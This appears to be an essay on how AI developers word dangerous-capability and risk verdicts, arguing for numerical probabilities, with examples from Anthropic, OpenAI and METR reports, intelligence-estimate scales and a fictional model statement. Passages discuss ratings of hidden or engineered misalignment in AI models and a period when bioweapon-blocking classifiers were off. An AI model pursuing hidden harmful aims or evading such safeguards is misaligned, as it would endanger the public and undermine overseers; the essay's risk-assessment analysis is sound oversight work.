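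Anthropic later changed its rating for known weapons, although the models had not changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. A search of the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". An exceedance probability for Opus 4.6 should not have changed, because the gap was in the safeguards, not the model's abilities.

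The threshold verdicts use different language:

| Developer | Model | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | "does not cross" CBRN-4, but ruling it out is "less clear" than the company would like |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | "does not cross" CBRN-4, but ruling it out is "becoming increasingly difficult" |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (2026) | "treating" the models as High in biological and chemical risk |
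| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | "treat" the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities |

None of these verdicts comes with a probability. "Treat" is especially hard to interpret because, under the rule-out standard, a developer may treat a model as having a capability when the probability that it does is just 10%, but should treat it as lacking the capability only when that probability is very small. Anthropic uses "treat" in both ways in a single sentence about Opus 5.5.

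OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model "meets our Critical threshold" for cyber capabilities. This is more definite than "Treating as High", because OpenAI also uses that phrase as a precaution.

Google reports whether a model has reached an alert threshold and whether it has reached the critical level. In 2025, for example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1. Readers could learn from this that the model might be close to that level, but not how likely it was to have reached it.

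### How rating words hide the reasoning

In its February report, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research and development "very low" in the summary table but "low for the time being" in the detailed section. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the August rating as staying at "low", which would be a rise for someone who had read only the February table. If Anthropic had attached a probability range to each word, readers could tell whether anything had changed.

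In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low". It did so because recent incidents had left it less certain, although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Senior staff disagreed about the decision, according to a review that Anthropic commissioned from its own model Mythos 5. The Next Web quotes the model's description of the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company".

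A probability should include doubt about the argument behind it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an argument is sound, and puts the risk at 0.1% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so reporting only the 0.1% would leave out most of the risk.

Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating but points out that Anthropic's own claims required it. Anthropic calls the risk from one component, deliberately engineered misalignment, "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts. If Anthropic had given numbers, anyone could have spotted this by adding up the components.

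Words also make it hard to see how separate arguments combine. In the August report, Anthropic concludes that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and supports this with four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Four modest arguments can justify a strong conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but the wording doesn't show how independent Anthropic assumed they were.

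### What readers understand by "unlikely"

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an estimate that the CIA's Sherman Kent had helped write described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

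Kent proposed a fixed range for each term. "Almost certainly not", for instance, would mean about 7%, give or take five percentage points. Some of his colleagues resisted, and he called them "poets" and those who wanted numbers "mathematicians".

Fixed ranges don't help much if readers ignore them. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked people to read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and estimate the probabilities the sentences were meant to convey. Readers gave figures closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their answers depended partly on their views about climate change. Putting the numerical range beside the probability word in each sentence worked better than a separate table of definitions. The same group found the same pattern in a larger study (2014) covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

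Negative wording makes the problem worse. Michael Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data from the first experiment and found that readers' estimates for "very unlikely" varied more, and were further from the intended values, than their estimates for "very likely". Many phrases in CBRN verdicts are negative, including "does not cross", "not negligible" and "cannot rule out".

A developer with a very safe model should want to publish a number. If it writes "very unlikely" to mean 2%, many readers will probably assume a higher figure.

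Even readers who know a scale may use the wrong one. The table compares the IPCC's terms with those in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
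| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |

The US intelligence and IPCC definitions of "unlikely" overlap only between 20% and 33%. A 40% probability is "unlikely" on the US scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's, and 15% is "very unlikely" on the US scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC's.

The difference could change a decision. In the earlier illustration, classifiers were worthwhile above a 5% probability, and limiting advanced biology to vetted users was worthwhile above 20%. A probability described as "unlikely" would justify both measures on the US scale, but could justify both or neither on the IPCC scale.

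Directive 203 also tells analysts not to state an event's likelihood and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence. The phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" does this. It could mean that the best estimate is low but new evidence might easily change it, or that the risk might turn out not to be low.

### Objections to publishing a number

Evidence from forecasting suggests that exact probabilities can carry information that broad categories lose. A common objection is that a figure such as 13% is falsely precise, because it looks like a measurement but comes from a dozen people making educated guesses. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman et al., 2018) rounded nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

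Those forecasters had answered many questions and learned the results, which CBRN assessors can rarely do. The assessors' figures may therefore need more rounding. But replacing 13% with "unlikely" still discards information, and a range can show the imprecision without hiding the estimate. Decimal places would be pointless for a CBRN threshold, but the difference between 2% and 6% matters because it can determine whether classifiers are worth having.

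Legal exposure is an objection to publishing the number that is harder to dismiss. If a model contributes to an attack, the victims' lawyers will quote the developer's 13% in court and ask why it released the model. A developer may reasonably fear this more than a dispute about the meaning of "low". But a phrase like "near the border" would also be awkward in court, and leaving a number out of a public report doesn't remove it from internal emails.

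Documenting the basis for a probability may also offer some legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A 13% estimate with a documented method is probably easier to defend under that exemption than an unexplained adjective. The estimate wouldn't settle a negligence claim, where the main question might be whether a 13% probability warranted stronger safeguards.

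Headline writers would certainly misuse the figure. A headline such as "Company admits 13% chance its AI will cause bioweapon attack" would be wrong, because the 13% refers to what the model can do. The developer can make this mistake less likely by explaining the difference in the same sentence as the figure: "We think there is a 13% chance that the model has this ability, which is not the chance that anyone will use it in an attack." Some newspapers will still get it wrong, but they can also misreport a risk described only in words.

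The main argument for reporting the probability as a number is that other people can use it. Readers can compare it with a preset cut-off or with last year's figure. Specialists can check whether the developer's conclusion matches what they said, and an outside reviewer can state how far their own estimate differs.

### The survey with a missing answer

Probabilities don't help readers if the summary is wrong about who gave them. The best-documented example comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff about the automation of AI research, not weapons. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) describes how the company used the survey.

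Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to rule out that Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the Risk Report that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

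| | First answers | After follow-up | Implied by the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Some other answer | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped this criticism from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, but it recommends that readers use the original version.

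One missing answer out of 16 would hardly change the result. The wide answer option matters more, because "none of the participants believed" would be true whether all 16 had put the probability at 2% or at 45%. A developer with a 5% cut-off for safeguards would learn almost nothing from it. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

The follow-up was also one-sided, because Anthropic questioned only the employees whose answers implied more danger. It could correct any who had imagined an easier task than the survey intended and answered too high, but not any who had imagined a harder task and answered too low. METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. It had no reason to think that strong pressure occurred, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

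The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, the level of protection that a positive result could have triggered, and a label above the main question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR asked for neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments with software developers, that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work.

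METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the Risk Report. A poor summary is therefore easy to miss when the conclusion is correct.

The same thing could easily happen with a panel of virologists, because the public usually sees a count ("no expert believed...") that doesn't show how sure each person was. The developer should publish how many people it asked, how many answered, and what they said before and after any follow-up. If it questions the people who gave the highest answers, it should also question those who gave the lowest.

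### A model statement

The statement below is for Larch 4, a fictional model, and all the figures are invented. The last column lists what the developer leaves out of the public version and shows only to an outside reviewer.

| Part | Public text | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Suppose that fewer than 1 in 100 people with a science degree, $50,000 and one year would complete every stage in annex A using the best tools of 2023. Would at least 5 in 100 do so using the release version of Larch 4, with safeguards off and the tools available on 1 November 2026? | Annex A, which defines the stages and the severity of the weapon |
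| Probability and range | 13%. A similar panel with the same evidence would probably arrive at a figure between 5% and 21%. This is the chance that the model has the ability, not the chance of an attack. | Nothing |
| Method | The figure is the mean of twelve second-round answers with equal weights. We chose this rule before anyone answered. | Nothing |
| Spread | Answers ran from 2% to 42%, with a median of 9%. The four laboratory specialists averaged 21% and the other eight members averaged 9%. | Who gave which answer |
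| Main disagreement | Two laboratory specialists think that beginners would notice and correct the model's errors at one stage, and two think they would not. | The stage and the errors |
| People asked | We invited 19 people and 14 accepted. Two left after the first round, having answered 10% and 25%. The mean excludes them. | Names |
| What they saw | The laboratory specialists each spent three days with an earlier version that did not refuse requests. One repeated a day's work on the release version. The other members read the briefing pack and 40 randomly chosen transcripts, without the hazardous details. | Full transcripts and ratings |
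| Second-hand parts | The assessor relied on the specialists to judge whether the protocols would work, and on our staff for the claim that the two versions have similar abilities. | Staff's comparison of the two versions |
| Assessor | A policy lead at our company with a degree in economics and no laboratory experience, who adopted the panel's figure unchanged. | Nothing |
| What would change the figure | An uplift trial ends in February 2027. The assessor gives a 25% chance that it will find a material effect. The probability would then rise to 34%. Otherwise it would fall to 6%. | The trial's scenarios |

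The range comes from the spread of the twelve answers. Their standard deviation is about 12 percentage points, which gives the mean a standard error of 12/√12, or about 3.5 points. A second panel's mean would have a similar error, so the typical difference between the two means is 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points. About nine in ten differences should be within 1.645 times that typical difference, or roughly 8 points either way. The range is approximate because the answers are lopsided, and it doesn't cover mistakes that every panel would share, such as a weakness in the version they tested.

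Readers can also check the last row. Before the trial, the average of the two possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the current figure, and 0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 6% = 13%. If the developer had written that the probability would either rise to 34% or stay at 13%, the current figure would be too low.

With cut-offs of 5% and 20%, Larch 4 needs classifiers but not restricted access. However, the top of the range and the laboratory specialists' average are both just above 20%. The statement shows that the case for restricting access depends on a dispute about one stage, which the trial may help to settle. Including the two people who left would have raised the mean only to 14%.

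The statement should also give the panel members' scores on any seed questions. OpenAI may already have suitable questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model estimates the probability that experiments will support given hypotheses, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Panel members could answer the same questions before the results become public.

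### What to withhold and how to check it

Some findings are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual restrictions would reveal sensitive information about biological threats. They used simple, open-ended prompts, as an adversary without specialised knowledge might. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas, but published a short verdict that the model "shows weakness" in devising biological threats.

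Withholding the findings was reasonable, but the verdict Turner quotes doesn't include either expert's probability. Two figures, such as 4% and 15%, would have revealed nothing about how to make a weapon. An attacker might learn from a high figure which model to try, but a developer's public announcement that it treats a model as High provides the same information.

Developers can also redact too much. When Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the misalignment section of its August report, the model objected that the company had completely removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment, and argued that it could have published a more abstract version. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. An AI model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer, especially when assessing its own developer, but Mythos 5 had access to internal documents that the public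 couldn't see.

For a statement like the one for Larch 4, a human reviewer with the right clearance could do the following:

1. Before release, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the full record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The reviewer later computes the code again to confirm that the record is the original.
2. The reviewer recalculates the mean, the range and the number of missing answers from both rounds.
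3. The reviewer chooses which transcripts to read, instead of accepting a selection from the developer.
4. The reviewer asks the specialists with the highest and lowest answers whether the public text describes their reasons fairly.
5. The reviewer publishes a separate probability and says whether any redaction hides something that would change a reader's mind.

A hash can't prove that the original record was honest, so the reviewer also needs to speak to the specialists. The last step requires freedom to publish. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication and redacted nothing, but it had the right to veto the whole document. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to redactions. Outside reviews of chemical and biological determinations would need the same limit on company control, and the reviewer should also be able to publish a probability even when all the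 reasons for it have to stay secret.
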